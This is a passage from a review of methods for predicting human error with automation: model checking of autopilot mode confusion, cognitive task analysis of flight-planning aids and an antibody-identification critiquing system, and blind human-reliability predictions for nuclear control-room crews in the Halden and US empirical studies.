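This was a retrospective test. Rushby knew what had gone wrong, so he knew which modes and which belief to include in his model. He also writes that he has "no idea" whether the model accurately represents the real autopilot. *Model Checking Interactor Specifications* (2001) also applies model checking to Palmer's case, so it is a second test on the same known problem. The result is good evidence that the method can represent an error that a list of error modes would probably miss, but much weaker evidence that an analyst who had never read Palmer's report would have found that error.

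The search also doesn't estimate how often a disagreement would occur. The program needs to find only one sequence that leads to a disagreement, and it would report it whether pilots turned the wheel at that moment on one flight in ten or one in a million.

### What happened when Rushby repaired the model

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already analysed the case by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft is holding the target altitude. Rushby put this change into his model and ran the program again.

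The repair fixed the original problem, but the program found another. If the pilot told the repaired autopilot to hold its current altitude partway through the climb, the autopilot cancelled capture. The pilot still expected the aircraft to stop at the target altitude after resuming the climb. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might conflict with other goals, but they had not reported this conflict. Rushby changed the model so that holding an altitude only suspended capture.

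A third run found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling-off would expect this to cancel capture, but the aircraft would keep levelling off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode. The program then explored all seven reachable states and found no disagreement.

That last result is only partly reassuring, because Rushby's final rule changes the model of the pilot as well as the model of the autopilot. In the repaired model, pressing the button during levelling-off leaves both the autopilot and the pilot's belief unchanged, as if every pilot knew that the button did nothing at that point. A real pilot who thought the press had cancelled capture would still be surprised.

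Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any time. If a light showed whether capture was armed, and the pilot checked it before every action, the pilot's belief was correct after each action. Designers could use the same approach to compare displays with little effort, but it relies on pilots looking at the light and taking it in. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, some pilots took several minutes to realise that they had lost the glideslope signal, although they were looking directly at the display that showed the loss.

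The two later findings are more impressive as predictions than the first because Rushby had no incident to work back from. But they concern an imagined autopilot, and he did not test them on pilots.

### Design features that invite mode confusion

Nancy Leveson and colleagues took a different route, listing features of a design that are likely to confuse its operators. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, give six categories:

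| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | A descent of 2,500 feet a minute and a descent angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same in one cockpit's display |
| Inconsistent behaviour | The pilot has to act when the aircraft is too fast, but the automation corrects the speed itself when it is too slow |
| Indirect mode change | The autopilot starts levelling off without a command |
| Lack of feedback | The mode display stays the same when the automation interrupts a descent |
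| Limits on the operator's authority | The automation overrides a command to keep the aircraft within safe limits |
| Unintended side effect | Choosing a faster climb also cancels the level-off |

An analyst can use this list without knowing what any particular pilot believes. Leveson and Palmer found the MD-88 problem by looking for indirect mode changes in a description of the software. But they learned that a software description was not enough to identify such errors, and the group's later work added a model of what the user expects.

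Rodriguez and colleagues applied the approach to a flight management system loosely based on that of the MD-11 airliner. They found that if the aircraft went too fast on its descent path, the automation would level it off without changing the mode display. They suggested announcing when the descent stopped and restarted. They had invented much of the system's detail, so the study demonstrated the approach on a realistic example but could not reveal a fault in a real aircraft.

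They also left it to human-factors experts to decide whether each flagged feature was a real problem. This could be a lot of work, since an autopilot changes mode by itself on every normal level-off. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, found 52 transitions in a driving system that broke at least one of their rules for a clear interface. Any of these might confuse a driver, but researchers would have to watch drivers use the system to know how many are false alarms.

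### Generating errors from a task model

The methods described so far trace errors to a false belief about how the automation works. A person who knows how it works can also make a mode error by failing to notice its present state. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) can describe such errors because it classifies an error by where the person departed from a model of the correct task and what information they failed to attend to.

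The task model is more formal than an ordinary hierarchical task analysis because each activity can have conditions for starting, repeating and finishing it. For the MD-88, an analyst could give the activity "select a faster climb" the starting condition "the autopilot is not levelling off". A pilot who overlooks the mode display may begin the activity when that condition is false. The task model represents this error as a correct action under the wrong condition, which an ordinary list of steps would not show.

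The taxonomy only classifies errors, but Bolton describes two of his earlier methods for generating them automatically. The first, from 2012, replaces the correct actions at the bottom of the task model with versions that can go wrong, for example by being left out, repeated or done too early. The second, which he published with Ellen Bass in 2013, is based on the assumption that people can overlook the conditions in the task model, and so skip, repeat or wrongly begin whole activities. A model checker can then search for generated errors that lead to a dangerous state.

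With these methods, the analyst doesn't have to think of each error but still has to know the conditions. An analyst who did not realise that levelling off changes what the wheel does would have no reason to write that condition into the task. Bolton also assumes a trained operator who knows the task, so his approach suits slips of attention. Gaps in knowledge, like that of the pilots who did not know that the throttles would advance again, are easier to represent with a mental model like Rushby's.

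Bolton supports the taxonomy by showing that it can account for every error in two older classifications, Erik Hollnagel's list of visible error forms and Reason's list of slips. This is a useful check for gaps, but it does not show which of the generated errors people will make.

### Finding out what pilots believe

Comparing two state machines is only as good as the one that models the user's understanding, and researchers have built that model in different ways. Rushby based it on what he thought a pilot might plausibly assume. Bredereke's *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* studied a robotic wheelchair called Rolland, taking the mental model from a user interview and the machine model from the wheelchair's program code. An interview can uncover beliefs that an engineer would not guess, but other users may hold different ones.

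Degani and colleagues took the pilot's model of an airliner's autopilot from the manufacturer's training manuals and built the machine model from extensive simulator flights. Of these studies, this one comes closest to a real discovery. Degani and Heymann explain the finding in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* with the example of an aircraft that began levelling off at 7,000 feet while climbing to 9,000. At 8,500 feet, air traffic control tells the crew to descend. If they set 6,000 feet, the aircraft keeps climbing despite the new setting. If they set 8,000, it descends and levels off there. The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below 7,000 feet, where levelling-off began, and the cockpit display does not show that number.

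The manuals did not mention this condition and implied that setting any altitude below the aircraft at that stage would cancel the level-off. Degani and Heymann describe the actual rule as "practically unknown" to pilots. Better training alone would not help, because a pilot who knew the rule would still not have the number needed to apply it.

Both papers cite as evidence a report from a crew who were passing 26,500 feet on the way to 27,000 when a controller told them to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing slowly to 28,500 feet before the controller asked about it. The report confirms that the autopilot surprised real pilots, but it is weaker support for the specific discovery, because a crew who believed the manuals would have expected the aircraft to keep climbing. The model predicts that such a crew would be surprised in the opposite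 case, when they set 8,000 feet and the aircraft follows the new setting. The report was also already in NASA's database, so it could not test a forecast made in advance.

*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, provides better evidence about how many pilots lack the relevant knowledge. They asked 89 airline pilots to explain a similar event, in which the crew set an altitude below the aircraft while it was levelling off and it continued to climb. About 49% gave only sound explanations, 42% gave no sound explanation, and the rest gave a mixture. This was one of five scenarios. The share giving only sound explanations was 83% when the aircraft overshot the radio beam to the runway after a sharp turn, but only 21% when a correctly programmed descent missed its altitude restrictions. Flight experience did not predict how well pilots performed.

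These percentages show that a single mental model cannot represent all pilots. An analyst who assumed that every pilot understood the level-off would fail to predict that it would surprise perhaps half of them. The percentages are not error rates, because the pilots knew the outcome and only had to explain it. They also don't test a forecast, because the researchers chose the events partly from surprises that pilots had already reported.

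The developers of a new decision aid could collect the same kind of information before release. They could describe a few situations to trial users, such as an order that produces no alert, and ask what the software is doing. Each common answer could become a separate mental model to run against the specification. The developers could record the surprises this predicts, then see whether they occur in a simulator. Unlike the MD-88 analysis, this would be a blind test.

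## Flight-planning aids: what cognitive task analysis anticipated

A pilot who knows exactly how a decision aid works can still make a poor decision with it, because the aid may leave out something an expert would consider. Analysts use cognitive task analysis to find out what experts consider and so predict where an aid's advice is likely to be worse than its users' own judgement.

### From an expert's story to a predicted error

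In 1989 the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues published the critical decision method, a widely used form of cognitive task analysis. An analyst asks an expert to recall a real incident that was hard enough to require their experience, because experts and novices may act much alike on routine days. An airline pilot, for example, might recall flying around a line of storms. The analyst and the expert then go through the incident several times.

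1. The pilot tells the story without interruption.
2. The analyst and the pilot put the events on a timeline and mark each point where she could have acted differently.
3. At each of these points, the analyst asks what she could see, what she wanted to achieve and which alternatives she considered. She might explain that she stayed well to the west because summer storms in that area often grow faster than the forecast suggests.
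4. The analyst changes the facts. What if fuel had been low? What would a new first officer have done?

The analyst sorts the answers into cues (the shape of the storm on radar), goals (a safe margin, then fuel) and strategies (pass on the side the storm is moving away from), and compares each with what the aid can do. This pilot doubts the forecast, but route-planning software might plan routes as if it were certain. The analyst therefore predicts that the software will sometimes suggest a route too close to a storm that could spread, and that some pilots will accept it. Her goals may reveal another gap, because software that computes the shortest route doesn't account for her willingness to burn extra fuel for a wider margin. She may end up with less margin than she would have chosen.

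These predictions are more specific than SHERPA's "check omitted" because they describe when the advice will be bad and what the user would have to think of to reject it. The interview supports that part of each prediction, but not the claim that the user will accept the advice. The pilot in this example distrusts forecasts, so a designer could just as reasonably predict that she would reject the software's route. Designers would have to test the software with pilots to find out.

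### Three versions of a flight-planning tool

Smith, Layton and McCoy's *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* describes a tool for changing an aircraft's route in flight, based on a cognitive task analysis of five airline crews in a simulator. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested three versions of the tool on 30 airline pilots, ten per version, in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. Every version showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and calculated the time and fuel for any route the pilot was considering.

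- With the sketching version, pilots drew their own route by clicking on one navigation point after another.
- The on-request version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain, then ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had all these functions, but it displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

Each pilot trained for about 90 minutes, then worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

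The researchers knew that the computer treated the forecast as certain, and they chose the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to expose this flaw. The automatic suggestion was an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge, when a western route was more sensible. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, as did three with the on-request version and four with the automatic one.

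Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in their longer NASA report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan (four pilots compared with one). If the design had made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still appear by chance about 30% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). Four acceptances among ten pilots are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the experiment provides very little information about how often pilots would accept such a plan.

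The team also ran the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) concluded from both groups' results, in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, that a poor recommendation early in someone's thinking can strongly influence them to make a poor decision. The dispatchers' results make this effect more believable than it would be from the pilots' results alone.

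Taking away the computed routes would also have led some pilots to choose worse ones. In the second case, from Oakland to Joliet, four of the ten sketching pilots chose a route south of a storm and into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north. In the third case, one sketching pilot chose a route all the way around the east side of the weather, which used 24% more fuel than the western route.

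### Why pilots accepted the poor route

In the San Antonio case, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out detailed routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the ten who sketched. This does not fit the obvious explanation that pilots trusted the computer and stopped thinking. Several of the pilots with the automatic version produced the western route, saw that its last third crossed an area of moderate turbulence, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's eastern route, apparently without asking whether the storms on either side might close in. One pilot who did this said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

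The recommendation had therefore changed how these pilots compared the routes. They could return to it once they had found a fault in their own plan, so they held the western route to a test that they did not apply to the eastern one.

The first case, a flight from Portland to Northbrook, is better evidence that a recommendation can also change which information people look at. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. The ten who were sketching had to choose each leg themselves. At one navigation point they zoomed in and saw that the most efficient leg passed close to the forecast storm. Six of them chose a more cautious route, and some talked about the storm moving further than predicted. Eighteen of the other 20 accepted the computer's route, typically after checking it on the national map, where it looked fine. All ten sketching pilots displayed the network of airways, but only five of those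 with the automatic version did. In the San Antonio case, by contrast, every pilot looked at the radar, and the groups did not clearly differ in which kinds of data they displayed.

Think-aloud reports are reasonable but not conclusive evidence for this account. Someone building a route leg by leg has more to talk about than someone looking at a finished one, and a pilot may have doubted the forecast without mentioning it.

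Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation to guide a designer. They had a point. A designer who hears that pilots over-rely on the tool can do little except tell them not to. One who knows that pilots never examine the risky leg can have the computer warn them when a suggested route passes close to a developing storm, or show the best route on each side of it so that they have to compare the two. (Neither remedy was part of the experiment, and the researchers warned that pilots might fixate on whichever alternatives the computer offered.)

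### Predictions made before the experiment

Layton and colleagues distinguish what they predicted from what surprised them, which makes the study unusually useful here.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Sketching pilots will have trouble finding efficient routes | Supported: four of ten took the slower southern route to Joliet |
| Pilots may overlook the headwinds on that southern route | Supported: three sketching pilots never displayed the winds on the map |
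| Pilots with automatic suggestions will explore fewer alternatives in detail | Supported in the first case, but reversed in the San Antonio case |
| Some pilots with automatic suggestions will accept the poor eastern route | Supported: four of ten did, though so did four of the other 20 |

The researchers foresaw the most important error, accepting bad advice that ignored the uncertainty in the forecast, but they did not predict how many pilots would make it. They were also partly wrong about how it would happen. They expected these pilots to look at fewer alternatives, but in the San Antonio case the pilots looked at more. A designer relying on that prediction might have required pilots to draw a second route before accepting the computer's. Most of the pilots who took the poor route would probably have drawn one anyway.

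The designers also missed an effect that their own theory implied. They had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about errors in the forecast, but did not realise that this applied to the Portland case, where the sketching pilots' caution surprised them. They remarked that they had neglected uncertainty just as the pilots with the automatic version had. They concluded that general predictions are not enough, and that designers need to work out what users might think and do in each of a wide range of scenarios.

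Pilots in the experiment also made errors that were not among the stated predictions. Some planned the first part of the flight using the forecast when they needed the current weather, apparently without realising which one was on the screen. Others did not know how to read the wind charts. An analyst using SHERPA, which has an error mode for retrieving the wrong information, could have found both problems, so the two methods could complement each other.

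Layton and colleagues say they made their predictions before they had the results, which is easier to believe because they also describe what they missed. But they built the tool, knew its flaw and chose a case that would trigger it. A company releasing a new aid would also have to predict which situations its software handles badly, and that may well be harder than predicting what users do once it has gone wrong.

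### An aid that lets the user go first

If an early answer distorts people's judgement, the computer could wait before answering. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues built an aid that does this for hospital laboratories, where technologists look for antibodies in a patient's blood that would attack transfused red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's plasma with samples of red cells whose surface markers are known. If a sample does not react, the technologist can usually rule out antibodies to the markers it carries. But a weak antibody may not react, and a technologist who rules it out too soon can reach the wrong diagnosis.

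In a critiquing system, the computer tracks the technologist's reasoning on screen and flags steps that conflict with its own knowledge, such as ruling out an antibody on weak evidence. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, compared technologists who used such a system with others who had no decision support. Across four cases, those with the aid misdiagnosed much less often (p < 0.000005). In a fuller 1999 account, the group reported that the aid's users also did better on a case that its knowledge did not fully cover. This result matters more than the average because an aid is most dangerous on the cases it gets wrong.

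That comparison cannot show whether users benefited from going first or just from having an expert system. A pilot study with 32 certified technologists, *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, comes closer because both groups had a computer. In one group, it completed parts of the analysis when asked, and in the other it criticised work the technologists did themselves. The first group made 29% more errors. Together with the flight-planning results, this is decent evidence that designers should consider when an aid gives its advice as well as how good the advice is.

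Omission errors are still possible with critiquing, because a technologist may make a mistake that the computer cannot detect and take the lack of a warning as approval. Critiquing is also less suited to problems where users struggle to produce a good first answer, as did the pilots who sketched a route into headwinds.

### Analysing work that a new tool will change

David Woods and Sidney Dekker described a more basic difficulty with cognitive task analysis in *Anticipating the Effects of Technological Change* (2000). An analyst studies how people work now, but a new tool changes the work. People take on new tasks, drop old habits, and find uses for the tool that its designers never intended. The expertise the analyst recorded may no longer be what users need, and the new errors may come from activities that did not exist at the time of the interviews.

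The researchers built the flight-planning tool from their original analysis of five crews, so those crews could not have used it. Interviews with them could have revealed that experienced pilots doubt forecasts, but not that a pilot would draw a good route, reject it for one fault and go back to a worse one the computer had already displayed, since this could happen only with the tool in use.

Woods and Dekker recommended treating a design as a hypothesis about how it will affect people's work, and testing it early with prototypes and staged scenarios. Practitioners can work through an imagined future incident, such as several aircraft converging under rules that are not yet in force, and show where the new arrangement fails. Before any airline had bought the flight-planning tool, Layton and colleagues did much the same in an experiment with a working prototype, and found that participants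 fell back on the computer's route.

A prototype trial represents early use much better than established use. The pilots in the experiment had 90 minutes of practice and saw only two automatic suggestions, both reasonable, before the bad one. A pilot who had received several hundred good suggestions over a year might check the next one less carefully, or might have learned from colleagues that the tool was unreliable around Texas storms. Each pilot also worked alone, whereas on a real flight a first officer or a dispatcher might have questioned the eastern route. Designers could extend the trial over weeks and use full crews, but they would need far more sessions to see each error, because the aid's failures would have to be rare enough that users didn't learn to expect them.

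It is also unclear how much the predictions depend on the analyst. SHERPA's results varied widely between analysts, and cognitive task analysts have even more freedom, because they choose the incidents, the experts and many of the questions. Layton and colleagues did not have a second team analyse the same task. Laura Militello and Robert Hutton came nearer to a direct test in 1998, when they taught graduate students a simplified set of interviews to use with firefighters and electronic-warfare operators. Specialists in those fields judged most of what the students gathered to be important. This suggests that beginners can collect useful material, but two analysts could both do so and still predict different errors. To test that, researchers would need to give several teams the same prototype and experts, record each team's predictions, and then watch people use the aid.

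## Nuclear control rooms: blind predictions of crew failures

Nuclear safety researchers have asked several teams of analysts to make predictions about the same task, recorded the predictions, and compared them with what control-room crews did. The crews followed written procedures and read instruments without computer advice, so the results are only indirect evidence about decision aids. They are relevant because the predictions were blind and the analysts had to estimate how often crews would fail as well as how.

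The main test used a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Fourteen licensed crews handled simulated accidents there in 2006, and 13 teams from industry, regulators and research institutes then predicted the results without seeing them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission helped run the project and published the overall findings in 2014 in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (HRA stands for human reliability analysis).

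### From a base rate to a probability

To estimate the chance of a serious accident, risk assessors combine the failure probabilities of a plant's pumps, valves and operators. For operators, they need a human error probability for each important action. In one simple method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), analysts start with a base error rate of 0.01 for working out what is wrong (diagnosis) or 0.001 for carrying out a known step (action). They multiply this rate by the ratings of eight performance-shaping factors, including stress, available time, training and the quality of the displays. Boring and Blackman documented the origins of these multipliers, most of which come from an older method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

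Suppose a crew has to find a leak after the instrument that would normally reveal it has failed. The analyst rates the display as missing or misleading (×50), stress as high (×2) and the problem as moderately complex (×2), for a combined multiplier of 200. But 0.01 × 200 is 2, and a probability cannot exceed 1. When three or more factors are worse than normal, analysts therefore apply a correction:

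probability = (base rate × multiplier) / (base rate × (multiplier − 1) + 1)

In this case the answer is 2/2.99, or 0.67. If the crew also has to close a valve under high stress, the analyst adds 0.001 × 2 for the action, which makes almost no difference.

The way the analyst classifies the problem makes a much larger difference:

| Analyst's choices | Calculation | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
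| Diagnosis, with a missing display, high stress and moderate complexity | 0.01 × 200, corrected | 0.67 |
| Diagnosis, with the missing display counted as high complexity (×5), and high stress | 0.01 × 10 | 0.10 |
| Action only, with high complexity and high stress | 0.001 × 10 | 0.01 |

All three rows describe the same crew and leak. The example is invented, but the two Halden teams that used SPAR-H disagreed on these points. A team from Idaho National Laboratory rated misleading instruments as a display problem, while a team from the NRC rated them as complexity, which has a much smaller maximum effect. The NRC team also treated most tasks as pure action. As far as the project's assessor could judge, the NRC team had followed the method's guidance.

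### Two accidents in the simulator

In this type of reactor, hot radioactive water flows through tubes inside three steam generators and boils the clean water around them. The first accident was a burst tube, which lets radioactive water into the steam system. The crew must identify the leaking generator and seal it off, then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the complex version, a steam pipe also broke, and the radiation readings that normally make the leak easier to identify were missing.

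In the second accident, the steam generators lost their water supply and began to boil dry. Once dry, they could no longer cool the reactor. A crew that cannot restore the supply has to start "bleed and feed", which means releasing hot water from the reactor and pumping in cold water. The procedure calls for this when the levels in two of the three generators fall below 12%. In the complex version, two of the three gauges were faulty and never showed a level that low, so a crew that waited for this signal would never start bleed and feed.

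The crews did not know which accidents to expect. Halden staff analysed the recordings without seeing the predictions, and a third group reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done. The analysts making the predictions received the procedures, descriptions of the accidents and information about the crews' training. They could ask questions, but they could not visit the plant or interview operators. For each action, they estimated the probability of failure, identified the main factors behind it and described how crews might go wrong.

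| Action | Version | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and seal off the leaking generator in time | Easy | 1 of 14 |
| Identify and seal off the leaking generator in time | Complex | 7 of 14 |
| Stop a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Indicator showed "open" | 0 of 7 |
| Stop a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Indicator showed "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators ran dry | Easy | 0 of 10 |
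| Start bleed and feed before the generators ran dry | Complex | 7 of 10 |
| Start bleed and feed within 25 minutes after they ran dry | Complex | 0 of 7 |

Simulator problems reduced the number of crews in the second accident to ten.

A "failure" in this table often means a missed deadline. All 14 crews eventually found and sealed off the leaking generator in both versions, but one missed the deadline in the easy version and seven missed it in the complex one. Some deadlines were based on trainers' expectations rather than the plant's physical limits, and the NRC admits this could make the definition of failure somewhat artificial. But the same crews ran both versions, so the increase from one failure to seven is good evidence that the complex version was much harder to diagnose.

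The relief valve case is the closest parallel to a decision aid that fails to give a warning. In the complex tube accident, the valve stayed slightly open after the crew had tried to close it. Every crew whose indicator correctly showed "open" shut the backup valve in time, but none of the crews whose indicator showed "closed" did. The crews that saw "closed" could have found the leak by checking the tank the valve discharged into, but nothing prompted them to look there, and the procedure directed them to the next step.

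The faulty gauges led crews to fail in several different ways:

| What the crew did | Number of crews | When they started bleed and feed |
|---|---|---|
| Realised that the gauges were wrong and acted on it | 1 | Just before the generators ran dry |
| Unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which triggered a different rule for starting | 2 | Before the generators ran dry |
| Suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the water supply | 2 | 4 and 7 minutes after |
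| Read the current levels without displaying the trends | 3 | 6 to 17 minutes after |
| Displayed the trends but did not react to them | 2 | 15 and 24 minutes after |

Only one of the three successful crews therefore succeeded because it understood the problem. In one of the two crews that suspected the gauges, the operators thought the readings were wrong but their supervisor disagreed. An analyst would have had to predict whether anyone would notice the fault and how a crew would settle such a disagreement.

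### Estimates for the hardest actions were too low

For the burst tube, the teams' probabilities for a single action typically differed by up to a factor of 100, even after the researchers set aside the highest and lowest estimates. For the lost water supply, they differed by a factor of ten or slightly more. Some teams' probabilities for all the actions fell within a factor of ten of each other, although the crews' failure rates ranged from zero to 100%.

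No method gave consistently high estimates. The same team could give one of the highest estimates for one action and one of the lowest for another. This is a problem for regulators, who sometimes use a simple method as a first screen on the assumption that it will overestimate the risk.

Many teams' estimates for the two hardest actions in the tube accident were too low to fit the results. Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012), in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, describe a team that estimated a 0.025 probability that a crew would miss the leaking valve when its indicator showed "closed". All seven crews missed it. At that probability, all seven would miss it in about one in 160 billion experiments. In the complex version, another team estimated a 0.02 probability that a crew would diagnose the burst tube late, and half the crews were late.

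Both teams used a method called ASEP (Accident Sequence Evaluation Program), whose developer had said that its estimates would generally be cautious. ASEP lets the analyst leave out diagnosis. Both teams did so for the tube accident, assuming that the crew had nothing left to diagnose after opening the right emergency procedure, so their estimates covered only errors in carrying out the steps. But the crews had to keep interpreting the plant's condition as they worked through the procedure. In the complex tube accident, most crews reached the right section without direction from the procedure, because they had noticed the water level rising in one generator.

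Individual teams often ranked the actions wrongly, especially in the tube accident, but their combined estimates put the four hardest actions in that accident in the right order. Pooling analysts' estimates therefore seems to help with ranking, as it may have done with SHERPA. It would do much less to correct the low estimates, because averaging can cancel out errors in opposite directions but can't remove an error that comes from an assumption many analysts share.

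### Recovery after a first failure

Most teams were too pessimistic about crews that had already failed once. Seven crews did not start bleed and feed before the generators ran dry, but all seven started it within the next 25 minutes, before the core would have been damaged.

Analysts usually assume that a crew that has failed at one step is more likely to fail at the next, because the same people are using the same procedure and may still hold the same mistaken belief. Many apply a rule from THERP. If *p* is the usual probability of failing at the second step, and the analyst judges the two steps to be moderately dependent, the new probability is

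(1 + 6*p*)/7

The Idaho team used a simplified version of these rules. For the easy version of the accident, it estimated a 0.058 probability that a crew would fail to start bleed and feed in the extra 25 minutes. The formula that accounts for the earlier failure raised this to 0.19. Its result can never fall below 1/7, or about 0.14, however easy the second step is.

In the simulator, the crews' situation became clearer after the first failure. The trend lines for the water levels went flat at different heights, which made it more obvious that the gauges were wrong. The crews also had more time and no longer had to divide their attention between the gauges and the water supply. A rule based on whether the people and procedures are the same does not account for such changes.

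The numbers are weaker evidence of pessimism than this explanation is. One of the ASEP teams estimated a probability of 0.31 for a second failure in the complex version. If that were correct, all seven crews would still succeed about 7% of the time. One crew also started with only a minute to spare. Many teams made high estimates, but this doesn't strengthen the statistical case against them, because the estimates were all tested on the same seven crews.

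### Good descriptions with poor probabilities

The teams did better at describing how crews would fail. The best descriptions came from analysts who looked for specific ways a crew could get into trouble, rather than rating a fixed list of factors. With MERMOS, a method used by the French utility EDF, analysts write several short accounts of a failure, each combining features of the accident, the equipment and the crew. For the harder actions, the assessors found that the crews' behavior supported both the features the analysts had named and the way they had combined them.

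Most of MERMOS's probabilities were compatible with the results, but overall they did not rank the actions well, and they differed less between easy and hard actions than the team's own descriptions would suggest. Across all the methods, analysts who gave richer descriptions did not produce probabilities that fitted the data better.

A description of how a crew might fail leaves out how often the conditions for that failure occur. Suppose an analyst foresees that a crew will miss the faulty gauges if it is absorbed in restoring the water supply and reads only the current levels. Three of the ten crews failed in much this way. To estimate the probability of this failure, the analyst also has to know how often crews are that absorbed and how many of them leave the trends off the screen. A careful study of the procedure can suggest that these things will happen, but it gives very little information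 about how often.

Forester, Dang and colleagues, in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, describe a team whose probabilities did improve. It used ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), another method that relies on detailed accounts of failure. Its probabilities for the tube accident were mostly a poor match, but those for the lost water supply were very close. The team had adjusted its estimates after seeing how the Halden crews handled the tube accident. All the teams had this opportunity, so they made the second round of predictions without knowing the outcome but with some knowledge of how the crews tended to work. Some teams did worse in the second round even though they could see the earlier results.

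Some teams that rated fixed factors made the opposite error, giving reasonable probabilities without identifying why crews had trouble. This happened mainly with the easy actions. The NRC could not tell whether the reasonable probabilities reflected a strength of these methods or a coincidence. Few failures occurred on those actions, so a wide range of estimates would have looked reasonable.

A designer might still prefer the team that described the failure well. A designer who reads that crews will trust two faulty gauges while they are busy elsewhere can show the trends on the screen by default or add an alarm for conflicting gauge readings. The designer would learn from a probability of 0.7 that the problem is urgent, but not what to change. A regulator deciding whether the plant is safe enough needs the probability, but the Halden results give much less reason to trust the probabilities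 than the descriptions.

### When several teams use the same method

At Halden, SPAR-H was the only method that two teams applied in the same form, so the researchers could rarely tell whether a poor estimate came from the method or from the people using it. They designed a second study to separate the two. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account, and *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) summarises the results.

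Four crews from a US plant handled three accident scenarios on their own training simulator. Nine teams of analysts made predictions. Two teams used each of four methods, and the ninth used a hybrid. This time the analysts could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the training staff. All four crews failed the hardest action, three failed the next hardest, and none failed the other two.

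For most actions, teams using the same method gave probabilities within about a factor of ten of each other. SPAR-H seemed less consistent than the other three methods. Most teams ranked the actions correctly, apart from some confusion between the two hardest. The teams agreed more closely than the Halden results had suggested, but a factor of ten is still large. In the earlier kidney alert example, it would be the difference between 50 and 500 wrongly dismissed alerts a year.

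Liao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to decisions that the methods leave to the analyst. One is whether to account for the crew noticing and correcting its own error. Some analysts left this out because they preferred a cautious estimate. Another is how long the crew will need. In methods that calculate the probability from the time available, a small change in the estimated time needed can greatly change the result when time is short.

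Many teams again underestimated the hardest action. Some had not analysed the accident in enough depth, and others had drawn the wrong conclusions from interviews with plant staff. Interviews are central to cognitive task analysis, so analysts using that method can also misjudge what crews will do, even after talking to the right experts.

The teams' estimates of how often crews would fail at the easiest action also differed considerably, although all of them ranked it as the easiest. Liao and colleagues suggest that the field has no agreed base rate of failure for a trained crew in good conditions. Many of the calculations start from that rate.

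It is unclear why agreement was better than at Halden. The plant visits may have helped, and analysts may find it easier to predict crews from their own country. Most participants also knew the Halden results, and some had taken part in that study, so they had probably learned not to leave out diagnosis. The factor of ten is a rough estimate of how much analysts differ, because only two teams used each method.

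### How little 14 crews reveal about rare errors

The results are much more useful for detecting estimates that are too low for hard actions than for confirming low estimates for easy ones. When seven of ten crews fail, the true failure rate is very unlikely to be near 2%. When none of 14 crews fails, the NRC calculates that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 13%. Predictions of 0.05% and 5% would then both appear to be right.

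Risk assessors often need probabilities of around 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below that level, researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. The simulated accidents at Halden typically took one to two hours each.

The researchers dealt with this partly by making some of the accidents very hard, so that more crews would fail. They also ranked the actions by difficulty, counting near misses and visible struggles as well as failures. These decisions were sensible, but they make the study a test of whether analysts can recognise a difficult situation rather than whether their small probabilities are accurate. Each crew also had only three people, fewer than at its home plant, which added to the workload. The observed failure rates should therefore not be used as estimates for a real control room.

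The same limit applies to tests of decision aids. A trial with 14 users may be enough to reveal a fault that misleads half of them, but it would most likely miss one that leads 1 in 200 users to accept a dangerous recommendation.

### Newer data and digital control rooms

Since these studies, researchers have tried to collect more data by recording operators' routine training in simulators, as in the NRC's SACADA database and the Korean HuREX programme. Operators train regularly, so these programmes can record far more attempts than a special experiment. But they can count errors only in the events that trainers choose to run, and a crew that has practised an event may do better than one that meets it for the first time.

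The NRC's staff have also developed a new method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. The analyst considers separately how a crew might fail to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do, carry out the action or coordinate with other teams. This addresses a clear weakness of the Halden predictions, because an analyst who considers understanding and deciding separately is less likely to treat a procedure as a list of buttons to press. Another blind test is needed to determine whether the method also produces more accurate probabilities.

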